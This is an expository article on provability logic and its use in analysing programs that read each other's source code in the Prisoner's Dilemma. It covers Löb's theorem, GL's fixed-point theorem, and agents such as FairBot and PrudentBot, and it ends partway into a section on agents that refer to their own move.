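# Provability logic as a replacement for proof search in the analysis of cooperating programs

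## Programs that read each other's code and decide by proof

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Its main system, GL (for Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb), adds to ordinary propositional logic a single operator, □, which means "it is provable that". Since 2013 a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists has applied this logic to a problem in game theory. Two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each has the other's source code, and each picks its move by looking for a proof about what the other will do. With GL, a short calculation shows how the match ends, without direct reasoning about enormous searches through possible proofs. The calculation describes idealised programs that can search without limit. Extending its results to programs with limited time requires further theorems about proofs of bounded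 length, and the method does not cover some agents, such as those that compare source texts character by character.

### The game and the exchange of source code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players move at the same time, and each either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
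|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both players then get 1, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. Cooperation can also be an equilibrium if the players expect to meet again an uncertain number of times, but the one-shot game has no later rounds.

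In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating even here. He reasoned that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each is choosing between 2 and 1. Howard found the argument unusual and wanted to test it without getting into questions of free will and backwards causation. He replaced the players with computer programs and adopted the economist Ken Binmore's suggestion that players might have their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a text) written on their foreheads. In Howard's imaginary tournament, each program receives the full text of its opponent as input before it moves.

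Howard's entry cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose five copies of it and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once. Each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of Howard's program gets 1 point against each of the five defectors and 2 against each of the other four copies, for a total of 13.

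A program can recognise its own text without containing a full quotation of itself, which would have to include a quotation of the quotation, and so on. Howard wrote such a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the program passes. Programmers call this technique quining. Howard printed a working version in BASIC and added, as the paper went to press, that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

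Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, generalised the idea. Players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program can read the others, and the programs' outputs are the moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that no player can raise their own payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The players are in such an equilibrium when both submit the self-recognising program, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The texts then match, and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the texts differ and CliqueBot defects.

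Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect. Tennenholtz proved that other games can also have many program equilibria. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold them. The payoffs possible in program equilibrium are exactly those that the players can reach with some combination of strategies, possibly randomised, and that leave nobody below their threat point. Tennenholtz's construction extends CliqueBot so that each program plays its part of the agreed combination if all the texts match and punishes the player whose text differs if they don't.

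### Identical texts and endless simulation

CliqueBot's cooperation depends on the exact characters of its text. Howard pointed out that anyone could copy his program, insert a few spaces in one line and alter the matching quotation. The new program recognises its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other and get 1 each, although they differ only in blank space. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the programs of CliqueBot's two discoverers would also have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee specified his in the language of recursion theory.

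Several modifications let these programs cooperate with slightly more opponents. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma. The economist Nakayama defined a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with any program that stands in a suitable equivalence relation to it. A programmer could also supply a list of acceptable opponents. But someone has to choose the relation or the list beforehand, and the program then defects against any opponent outside it, even one that would have cooperated.

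One might instead have the program run its opponent and see what it does. Row's program starts to simulate Column's program on the input it will receive, namely Row's program. If Column's program works in the same way, the simulated copy starts to simulate Row's program, which starts to simulate Column's, and neither ever returns a move. A limit on the number of simulated steps stops the regress without producing cooperation. If both programs simulate N steps and defect when no answer has appeared, each needs more than N steps to finish, so each times out on the other and both defect. (Randomisation offers a way round this: the program of Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates outright with a small probability and simulates the rest of the time.)

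A proof can establish what a program does without running it. For example, if every branch of a thousand-line program ends in "return C", a reader can tell what it outputs without executing it. If each player searches for a proof about the other, this need not lead to an infinite regress, because a proof is a finite text that a search can find. Working out what such searches find requires a theory in which statements about programs and proofs have a precise form.

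### Statements about programs as statements about numbers

The usual choice of formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its sentences concern only numbers, addition and multiplication, but programs and proofs are finite texts, and every finite text can be encoded as a number. PA can therefore express "program X returns C on input Y" as the claim that some number encodes a finished run of X on Y with output C. Similarly, "this text is a proof of φ" becomes the claim that a mechanical check succeeds on the numbers encoding the text and φ.

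Barasz and colleagues simplify the analysis by treating an agent as a formula X of PA with one free variable. Replacing the variable with the code number of another agent Y gives a sentence, X(Y). X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false. The sentence can also be written X(Y) = C, and its negation X(Y) = D.

Two notations for provability need keeping apart. "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim about PA from outside, that φ has a proof. "□φ" is a sentence inside the language of PA, true exactly when some number encodes a PA proof of φ. PA may or may not prove that sentence. Three facts, the derivability conditions, connect the two:

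- **Necessitation.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Whoever has a proof can have it checked mechanically, and PA can reproduce any finite check that succeeds.
- **Distribution.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ needs one more line to become a proof of ψ.
- **Internal necessitation.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The reasoning behind necessitation is itself elementary enough to carry out within PA.

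This list does not include the condition PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, but PA does not prove this about itself for every φ.

Self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For any formula F with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. The construction resembles Howard's program with its own text in quotation marks. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula G(x) to the code of G(⌜G⌝), the same formula applied to its own code. PA can express d because d is computable. Let G(x) be the formula "F holds of d(x)", and let ψ be G(⌜G⌝). Then ψ is the claim that F holds of d(⌜G⌝), and d(⌜G⌝) is the code of ψ itself. A version of the lemma with an extra variable for the opponent's code lets the definition of an agent mention the agent itself.

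### Löb's theorem

In 1955, Löb answered a question about sentences that assert their own provability. He showed that PA can prove □φ → φ exactly when it can prove φ.

*If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.*

By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ is provable in PA", only when it also proves φ. The Open Logic Project's textbook introduces the proof of the theorem with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then the conditional holds and its antecedent is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. X is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument fails in arithmetic because no arithmetic formula defines "true". There is a formula for "provable", and substituting it makes the argument a valid proof, but one that needs □φ → φ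 as a premise.

Assume, then, that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ with PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The proof runs:

1. PA ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distribution from line 2.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
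7. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. PA ⊢ ψ, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. PA ⊢ □ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
10. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at line 7. Everything before it holds for any φ at all.

Löb's theorem limits what can be proved about programs that search for proofs, because PA, if consistent, can never prove that such a search fails. Suppose PA ⊢ ¬□φ for some φ. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ. Necessitation then gives PA ⊢ □φ, so PA is inconsistent. A consistent PA therefore proves no sentence of the form ¬□φ, even when φ is absurd. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) uses the example 2 + 2 = 5. A system that proved "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.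 When φ is ⊥, a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent PA does not prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥.

Some agents must prove that others will find no proof, so the analysis needs theories slightly stronger than PA. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n the axiom that PA+n is consistent. The new axiom of PA+1 is ¬□⊥. The new axiom of PA+2 is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, because PA+1 proves a contradiction exactly when PA proves □⊥. In general, the axiom added to PA+n to form PA+(n+1) is equivalent to ¬□…□⊥ with n+1 boxes.

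PA+1 is enough for the simplest case, DefectBot, which always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects against any X, so PA also proves that this fact is provable. If PA also proved DefectBot(X) = C, it would prove a contradiction, which an axiom of PA+1 rules out. Hence PA+1 ⊢ ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C], while PA, if consistent, cannot prove this.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues define an agent that cooperates on the strength of a proof:

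```
FairBot(X):
    if PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C]:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The input X is the opponent's source code, and the diagonal lemma lets FairBot refer to itself. PA proves FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C] for every X.

An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers. By definition, FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Soundness then implies that X does cooperate, so FairBot never receives the payoff of 0.

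Some of FairBot's matches can be worked out without further theory. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. It also defects against CliqueBot, which provably defects against any program whose code differs from its own. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and designed another agent, PrudentBot, to correct it.

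FairBot also cooperates with itself, though this is harder to see from the pseudocode, which seems equally consistent with both copies cooperating because each has a proof that the other will, and with both defecting because neither has a proof. If each copy simulated the other instead of searching for a proof, neither would finish. The proof of cooperation uses Löb's theorem. Let F be the sentence FairBot(FairBot) = C. FairBot's definition gives PA ⊢ □F → F, so PA ⊢ F by Löb's theorem. The proof that each copy looks for therefore exists, and both cooperate.

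FairBot cooperates with itself because it needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. By the same one-line argument, an agent that defects if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects will defect against itself. Vladimir Slepnev first proved FairBot's self-cooperation in an unpublished 2012 draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof.

The short proof exploits an accident, namely that "my opponent cooperates with me" and "I cooperate with my opponent" are the same sentence when the players are identical. CliqueBot could manage that much. So take two FairBots with different source code, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, let A be the sentence FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C, and let B be FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C. Each agent cooperates if the other provably does, which gives a circle of two implications:

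1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A), from the two definitions.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both sentences contains all that is needed for a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

A FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with a FairBot specified in recursion theory, and neither program compares texts. In the same match, the two original CliqueBots would both have defected.

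### Why direct reasoning about the searches is untidy

A literal implementation of FairBot would hang against DefectBot, because a search through all possible proofs never ends when there is no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating agents as formulas, while LaVictoire and colleagues assume agents that can consult an oracle for provability. A program that always halts must stop searching at some proof length N and defect if it has found no proof by then.

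With that limit in place, the five lines above no longer work as written. Line 3 turns a proof of A ∧ B into a proof of A, which may be slightly longer. If the proof of A ∧ B already has length N, the proof of A can fall outside the search. Distribution has the same problem because it joins two proofs and adds a line. Necessitation replaces a proof with another whose length depends on how efficiently PA can describe checking the first. Someone who reasons about the programs directly has to track these lengths through every step and then show that the proof of cooperation is short enough for the programs to find. Barasz and colleagues describe such arguments as "difficult and untidy". They state that their theorems hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters", and leave the construction to the reader.

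Differences in encoding are another problem. The symbol □ hides a numbering of texts and a format for proofs, and two programmers working separately are unlikely to choose the same ones. FairBot₁ then searches for objects that are not proofs in FairBot₂'s format. The argument that the two programs cooperate works only if PA can prove that the same sentences are provable under both encodings. Showing this is routine for any sensible pair of encodings, but a direct analysis has to do it for every match.

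FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ do not both have to search for proofs in PA. Barasz and colleagues show that they still cooperate when they use different theories, provided that the theories share a core for which Löb's theorem holds and which suffices to prove the circle of implications. The two theories may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1, whose extra axiom is that PA is consistent.

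Relying on the theory with the false axiom preserves one of FairBot's two main properties but destroys the other, unexploitability. Assuming that PA is consistent, an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction always defects. The theory with the false axiom nevertheless proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot that relies on it cooperates and gets 0. This flaw is not visible in FairBot's pseudocode.

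The two proofs of self-cooperation make no reference to proof lengths or code numbers. Apart from the definitions of the agents, they use only propositional logic, the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem, all of which one can state using □ as a primitive symbol, without defining it in arithmetic.

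## The logic of provability and its fixed points

The formulas of GL contain variables p, q, r for unspecified sentences, the constants ⊤ (trivially true) and ⊥ (trivially false), the propositional connectives, and □, which can precede any formula, including one that already contains □. GL has no quantifiers and no vocabulary for numbers or programs, so a sentence such as "FairBot cooperates with X" can appear only as the value of a variable.

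### Axioms and rules

| | Form | As a fact about PA |
|---|---|---|
| Tautologies | every formula valid in propositional logic, such as □p ∨ ¬□p | PA includes propositional logic |
| Distribution | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | A proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B |
| Löb's axiom | □(□A → A) → □A | If PA proves that A follows from the provability of A, then PA proves A |
| Modus ponens (rule) | from A and A → B, infer B | PA has the same rule |
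| Necessitation (rule) | from A, infer □A | PA can reproduce the mechanical check of any proof |

Löb's axiom, read arithmetically, expresses Löb's theorem about PA in the language of PA itself. PA proves the axiom because it can formalise every step in the theorem's proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the axiom first appeared in modal form in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

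Necessitation allows □A to be inferred only when A is a theorem, and A → □A is not in general a theorem of GL. Under the arithmetical interpretation, that schema would mean that every true sentence is provable, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

The table omits internal necessitation, □A → □□A, because it follows from the rest. Let B be A ∧ □A.

1. A → (□B → B). Given A and □B, distribution yields □A, so both halves of B hold.
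2. □A → □(□B → B), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. □A → □B, by Löb's axiom.
4. □A → □□A, because □A is one half of B.

The formula □A → A cannot be an axiom of provability logic. If it were, □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, and necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and modus ponens would give ⊥.

### From GL to PA and back

A *realization* assigns a sentence of PA to each variable. It translates ⊥ as 0 = 1, keeps the connectives, and translates □ as the arithmetical formula for provability in PA. Arithmetical soundness links the two systems:

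*If GL ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ f(A) for every realization f.*

The proof goes through a GL derivation line by line. Each axiom translates into a theorem of PA, and both rules lead from theorems of PA to further theorems of PA.

When □ stands for a proof search, soundness turns a modal derivation into a guarantee that the search succeeds. Take the circular argument for two differently written FairBots. With ⊡A as an abbreviation for A ∧ □A, it becomes a single theorem:

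GL ⊢ ⊡[(□p → q) ∧ (□q → p)] → (p ∧ q)

Let p be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and q the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves the formula in square brackets from the agents' definitions, and by necessitation it also proves that the formula is provable. So PA proves p ∧ q, and both searches succeed. The same theorem applies to any two programs for which PA proves the two implications, regardless of how they are written. It gives no information about the length of the proofs, but length doesn't matter when the search is unlimited.

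Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, proved the converse, arithmetical completeness:

*If PA ⊢ f(A) for every realization f, then GL ⊢ A.*

Solovay's argument starts from a formula A that GL does not prove. Any such formula has a finite tree of "worlds" with A false at the root, where □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world above it. Solovay adds a starting point below the root and defines a function that climbs the tree. The function moves up to a world w only when it finds a PA proof that it will not come to rest at w. If PA is sound, the function never moves. But PA cannot rule out any of the worlds as its resting place, and the sentences "the function comes to rest at w" can be used to reproduce the tree's truth values inside arithmetic. This gives a realization of A that PA does not prove.

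Completeness means that GL proves every general law of provability that its language can express. If a formula is not a theorem of GL, no argument can establish it in PA for all sentences. To show that GL proves a formula, it is therefore enough to argue that PA proves it for arbitrary sentences, a method that *A primer on provability logic* recommends to people working on such agents.

When GL does not prove a formula, PA may still prove particular instances of it. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is some sentence p for which PA does not prove it either, but PA does prove it when p is 0 = 0. So if a variable stands for the move of a particular program, unprovability in GL does not show that a proof search will fail. A formula without variables has only one translation into arithmetic, and GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that translation. To settle a match, one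 therefore wants a formula for the outcome that contains no variables.

Solovay also showed that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given formula is a theorem of GL, whereas no such procedure exists for PA. The decision problem for GL is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, although the running time may grow much faster.

Neither theorem depends much on the choice of PA. Japaridze and de Jongh report in *The Logic of Provability* (1998) that both hold for every sound theory that has mechanically listable axioms and includes a weak arithmetic. This arithmetic allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers and has an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. For some still weaker theories, connected with polynomial-time computation, completeness is an open problem.

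### Equations with the unknown on both sides

When two programs search for proofs about each other, the sentence that describes a move appears in its own definition. For FairBot against itself, the definition is F ↔ □F. The diagonal lemma guarantees that PA has a sentence satisfying this equation but does not settle whether the sentence is true. One can solve the equation in GL.

The solution requires a condition on the formula. As Boolos (1994), in *The fixed point theorem*, defines it, a formula is *modalized* in p if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. So □p → q is modalized in p but not in q. The modal fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found independently in the mid-1970s, then reads:

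*If φ(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula ψ, without p and with no variables that φ lacks, such that GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ).*

By the uniqueness theorem, if GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ) and GL ⊢ χ ↔ φ(χ), then GL ⊢ ψ ↔ χ. Barasz and colleagues take both results from Per Lindström's 1996 introduction to provability logic.

Because ψ does not contain p, the self-reference is gone. If p is the only variable in φ, then ψ has no variables, as needed to settle a match. Japaridze and de Jongh remark that the theorem is partly disappointing for logicians. Anyone hoping that self-reference will produce sentences with essentially new properties has to look beyond propositional modal formulas, whose fixed points can all be written without it.

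An equation in which p stands outside a box can have more than one solution, or none. Every sentence solves p ↔ p, including both ⊤ and ⊥. The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution in a consistent theory, because ψ ↔ ¬ψ is a contradiction. Programs that respond directly to each other's moves can give rise to either equation. If two programs each copy the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the definitions. If one copies the other's move and the other does the opposite of the first, no outcome fits. In an earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, programs condition their actions on their opponents' output. Barasz and colleagues object that this approach yields several fixed points, or none, in many interesting cases.

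A box breaks this direct dependence. □p is true when p has a proof, and the truth value of p alone does not determine whether it has one, since some true sentences are unprovable.

A fixed point still exists under the weaker condition that every occurrence of p outside a box is positive, which roughly means that it is not negated. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) credits Albert Visser with the proof. The condition admits p ↔ p and excludes p ↔ ¬p. It does not guarantee a unique fixed point, and an equation with several inequivalent solutions leaves the outcome of a match undetermined.

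### Four equations solved

When all occurrences of p lie in a single boxed part, two steps produce the fixed point. The first replaces the boxed part with ⊤, and the second substitutes the result for p in the original formula. For ¬□p, the first step gives ¬⊤, which is equivalent to ⊥, and the second gives ¬□⊥. This is the simplest case of a procedure in Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*.

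| Equation | Boxed part replaced with ⊤ | Result put in for p | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | □⊤ | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬⊤, or ⊥ | ¬□⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | ⊤ | □¬⊤ | □⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | ⊤ → q, or q | □q → q | □q → q |

The equation **p ↔ □p** describes sentences that assert their own provability, which Leon Henkin asked about in 1952. Its solution is ⊤. GL proves ⊤ ↔ □⊤ because ⊤ is a tautology and necessitation gives □⊤. This solution means that all such sentences are provable, including "FairBot cooperates with itself".

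The equation **p ↔ ¬□p** has the solution ¬□⊥. To verify this, GL must prove ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, or equivalently □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because a contradiction implies everything. For the other direction, ¬□⊥ is the formula □⊥ → ⊥, so □¬□⊥ is □(□⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's axiom yields □⊥. Gödel's sentence "I am not provable" is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. An agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates satisfies this equation when it plays against itself. If PA is consistent, the agent cooperates, which PA+1 proves but PA does not.

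**p ↔ □¬p.** The fixed point is □⊥, since GL proves □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥ by the argument just given. The equation arises when FairBot meets a program that does the opposite of FairBot. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that this opponent cooperates, that is, that FairBot defects. FairBot's cooperation is therefore equivalent to □⊥. If PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, so FairBot defects and its opponent cooperates. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because that would prove PA's own consistency, so FairBot finds no proof that its opponent cooperates.

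The equation p ↔ (□p → q) has the fixed point □q → q. To verify this, GL has to prove (□q → q) ↔ (□(□q → q) → q). The two sides differ only in their antecedents, so it is enough to show that □q and □(□q → q) are equivalent. Löb's axiom gives □(□q → q) → □q. Since q → (□q → q) is a tautology, necessitation and distribution yield the converse, □q → □(□q → q). The auxiliary sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem, the arithmetical relative of the Santa Claus sentence, satisfies this equation with φ in place of q. Although its definition refers to itself, it is equivalent to □φ → φ, the premise of the theorem.

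To see why the recipe always works, we can write the formula as B(□D(p)), where □D(p) is the boxed part and B is the propositional formula around it. The first step gives H₀ = B(⊤), and the second gives H = B(□D(H₀)). For H to be a fixed point, □D(H₀) and □D(H) must be equivalent.

1. □D(H₀) → (H ↔ H₀). If □D(H₀) holds, it has the same truth value as ⊤, so B(□D(H₀)) has the same truth value as B(⊤).
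2. □D(H₀) → □(H ↔ H₀), from line 1 by necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation.
3. □D(H₀) → (D(H) ↔ D(H₀)). By lines 1 and 2, H and H₀ are equivalent and provably so, which allows one to replace the other anywhere in a formula.
4. □D(H₀) → □D(H), from line 3 in the same way as line 2.
5. D(H) → (□D(H₀) → D(H₀)), from line 3 by propositional logic.
6. □D(H) → □(□D(H₀) → D(H₀)), by necessitation and distribution.
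7. □D(H) → □D(H₀), by Löb's axiom.

Lines 4 and 7 are the two halves of the equivalence. If p occurs in several boxed parts, we replace one of them with ⊤ and solve the resulting equation, which has one fewer boxed part. We do this for each part in turn, then substitute each solution for p in the boxed part whose replacement produced it.

### Why there is only one solution

Suppose that φ is modalized in its variable and that p and p′ both solve the equation for φ. Let E be ⊡(p ↔ φ(p)) ∧ ⊡(p′ ↔ φ(p′)), the assumption that both equations hold and are provable.

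1. □(p ↔ p′) → (φ(p) ↔ φ(p′)). The variable occurs in φ only inside boxes, where provably equivalent sentences are interchangeable.
2. E → [□(p ↔ p′) → (p ↔ p′)], from line 1 and the two equations.
3. □E → □[□(p ↔ p′) → (p ↔ p′)], by necessitation and distribution.
4. □E → □(p ↔ p′), by Löb's axiom.
5. E → □E. E already includes the provability of each equation, and internal necessitation supplies the rest.
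6. E → (p ↔ p′), from lines 2, 4 and 5.

Line 1 fails if the variable occurs outside a box. When φ(p) is p, line 1 becomes □(p ↔ p′) → (p ↔ p′), an instance of the schema □A → A, which GL cannot include.

Löb's axiom is indispensable here because, as *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) points out, the existence of fixed points for all modalized formulas entails it. The proof is Löb's own argument, which needs only the fixed point of □p → q and the other laws of provability.

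### From modal formulas to sentences about programs

So far the solutions have been formulas of GL. The sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" is a long statement about code numbers, and it might still solve the same equation as some modal formula without being equivalent to it. Barasz and colleagues rule this out with a corollary. *A primer on provability logic* notes that the corollary is missing from Lindström's introduction but follows readily from the theorems there.

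*Let φ(p) be modalized in p, with no other variables. If S and S′ are sentences of PA such that PA ⊢ S ↔ φ(S) and PA ⊢ S′ ↔ φ(S′), then PA ⊢ S ↔ S′.*

For the proof, we substitute S for p and S′ for p′ in line 6. By soundness, PA proves the resulting implication. PA also proves its premise, because it proves both equations by assumption and their boxed versions by necessitation. Hence PA ⊢ S ↔ S′.

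Let S be the sentence that program X cooperates with program Y, and suppose that the definitions of the two programs give PA ⊢ S ↔ φ(S). The fixed-point theorem provides a formula ψ with GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and by soundness PA proves the translation of this equivalence. S and the translation of ψ satisfy the same equation, so PA proves them equivalent. X therefore cooperates with Y exactly when the translation of ψ is true, regardless of the programming language, the numbering of texts or how a program refers to itself.

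When the programs differ, their definitions give two equations, and substituting one into the other leaves a single unknown. For the two FairBots, the equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, so A ↔ □□A. The recipe gives □□⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, so FairBot₁ cooperates. The second equation then implies that FairBot₂ cooperates too.

The corollary requires PA to prove the equation, not merely that the equation be true. If PA is consistent, it has no proof of the false sentence 0 = 1, so 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1) is true. Similarly, let F be the sentence that FairBot cooperates with itself. On truth values alone, mutual defection fits the equation F ↔ □F as well as mutual cooperation does. But PA does not prove 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1), because that would amount to proving its own consistency. It does prove F ↔ □F, which follows from FairBot's source code, and any sentence for which PA proves that equation is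 equivalent to ⊤.

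## Agents defined by modal formulas

If PA proves a suitable equation about a match, the uniqueness result determines the match's outcome. Barasz and colleagues defined a class of agents, the *modal agents*, for which PA proves such an equation about every match between two members. A modal agent chooses its move based only on what PA proves about its opponent's moves against the agent itself and against certain simpler agents. Below, [X(Y)] is short for X(Y) = C, the sentence that X cooperates with Y, so ¬[X(Y)] means that X defects against Y.

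### Definition and rank

A formula is *fully modalized* if every variable in it lies inside a box. The definition then runs:

*An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every agent Z,*

PA ⊢ [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

The formula φ must be the same for every opponent Z, whether or not Z is a modal agent. It depends only on how Z plays against X and against each Yᵢ. Because φ is fully modalized, X responds only to what PA proves about these moves.

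An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent plays against it. An agent of rank 1 can also consider how the opponent plays against agents of rank 0, and so on. The ranks prevent an infinite regress in which each agent's definition refers to yet another agent. Barasz and colleagues compare this to Bertrand Russell's theory of types.

Arbital's *Modal combat* also describes rank as the largest number of nested boxes in an agent's formula, but that number can differ from the agent's rank. The formula □□[Z(X)] has two nested boxes but rank 0, because it refers to no third agent.

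### Four agents as formulas

| Agent | Its move against X | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | [CB(X)] ↔ ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot (DB) | [DB(X)] ↔ ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot (FB) | [FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)] | 0 |
| PrudentBot (PB) | [PB(X)] ↔ □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)]) | 1 |

The formulas for CooperateBot and DefectBot contain no variables, so they count as fully modalized. FairBot's formula is its pseudocode in symbols. PrudentBot adds a second test to FairBot's:

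```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA ⊢ [X(PrudentBot) = C] and PA+1 ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = D]:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The added test makes PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and it cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

PrudentBot's test against DefectBot refers to PA+1, although □ means provability in PA. The formula can still express the test because PA+1 is PA with one extra axiom, ¬□⊥. A PA+1 proof of φ becomes a PA proof of ¬□⊥ → φ if the axiom is made a hypothesis, and modus ponens recovers φ from that implication in PA+1. "PA+1 proves φ" is therefore written as □(¬□⊥ → φ). For PA+n, the hypothesis is ¬□…□⊥ with n boxes.

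LaVictoire and colleagues stress that PrudentBot must use a stronger theory to test how its opponent treats DefectBot than to test how its opponent treats PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that PrudentBot defects, a theory must therefore prove that PA has no such proof, which amounts to proving that PA is consistent. This is provable in PA+1 but not in PA. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would fail its own test and defect against itself.

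Since □ distributes over conjunction, PrudentBot's formula can also be written inside one box, as □([X(PB)] ∧ (¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)])). The parentheses around the implication are essential. Arbital omits them, and under the usual convention that ∧ binds more tightly than →, its formula describes an agent that cooperates with DefectBot. The antecedent then includes DefectBot's cooperation, which is refutable, so the implication is provable.

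PrudentBot followed an earlier attempt to improve on FairBot, a modal agent called Masquerade. According to LaVictoire's post announcing the results, Masquerade had almost all the desired properties but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found PrudentBot only after Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had written a program that computes the outcomes of matches.

### Agents that refer to their own move

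The definition lets an agent consider its opponent's moves but not its own. This seems to exclude some natural designs, such as an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that both players will make the same move. If P means that the agent cooperates and Q means that its opponent cooperates, the condition is P ↔ □(P ↔ Q).

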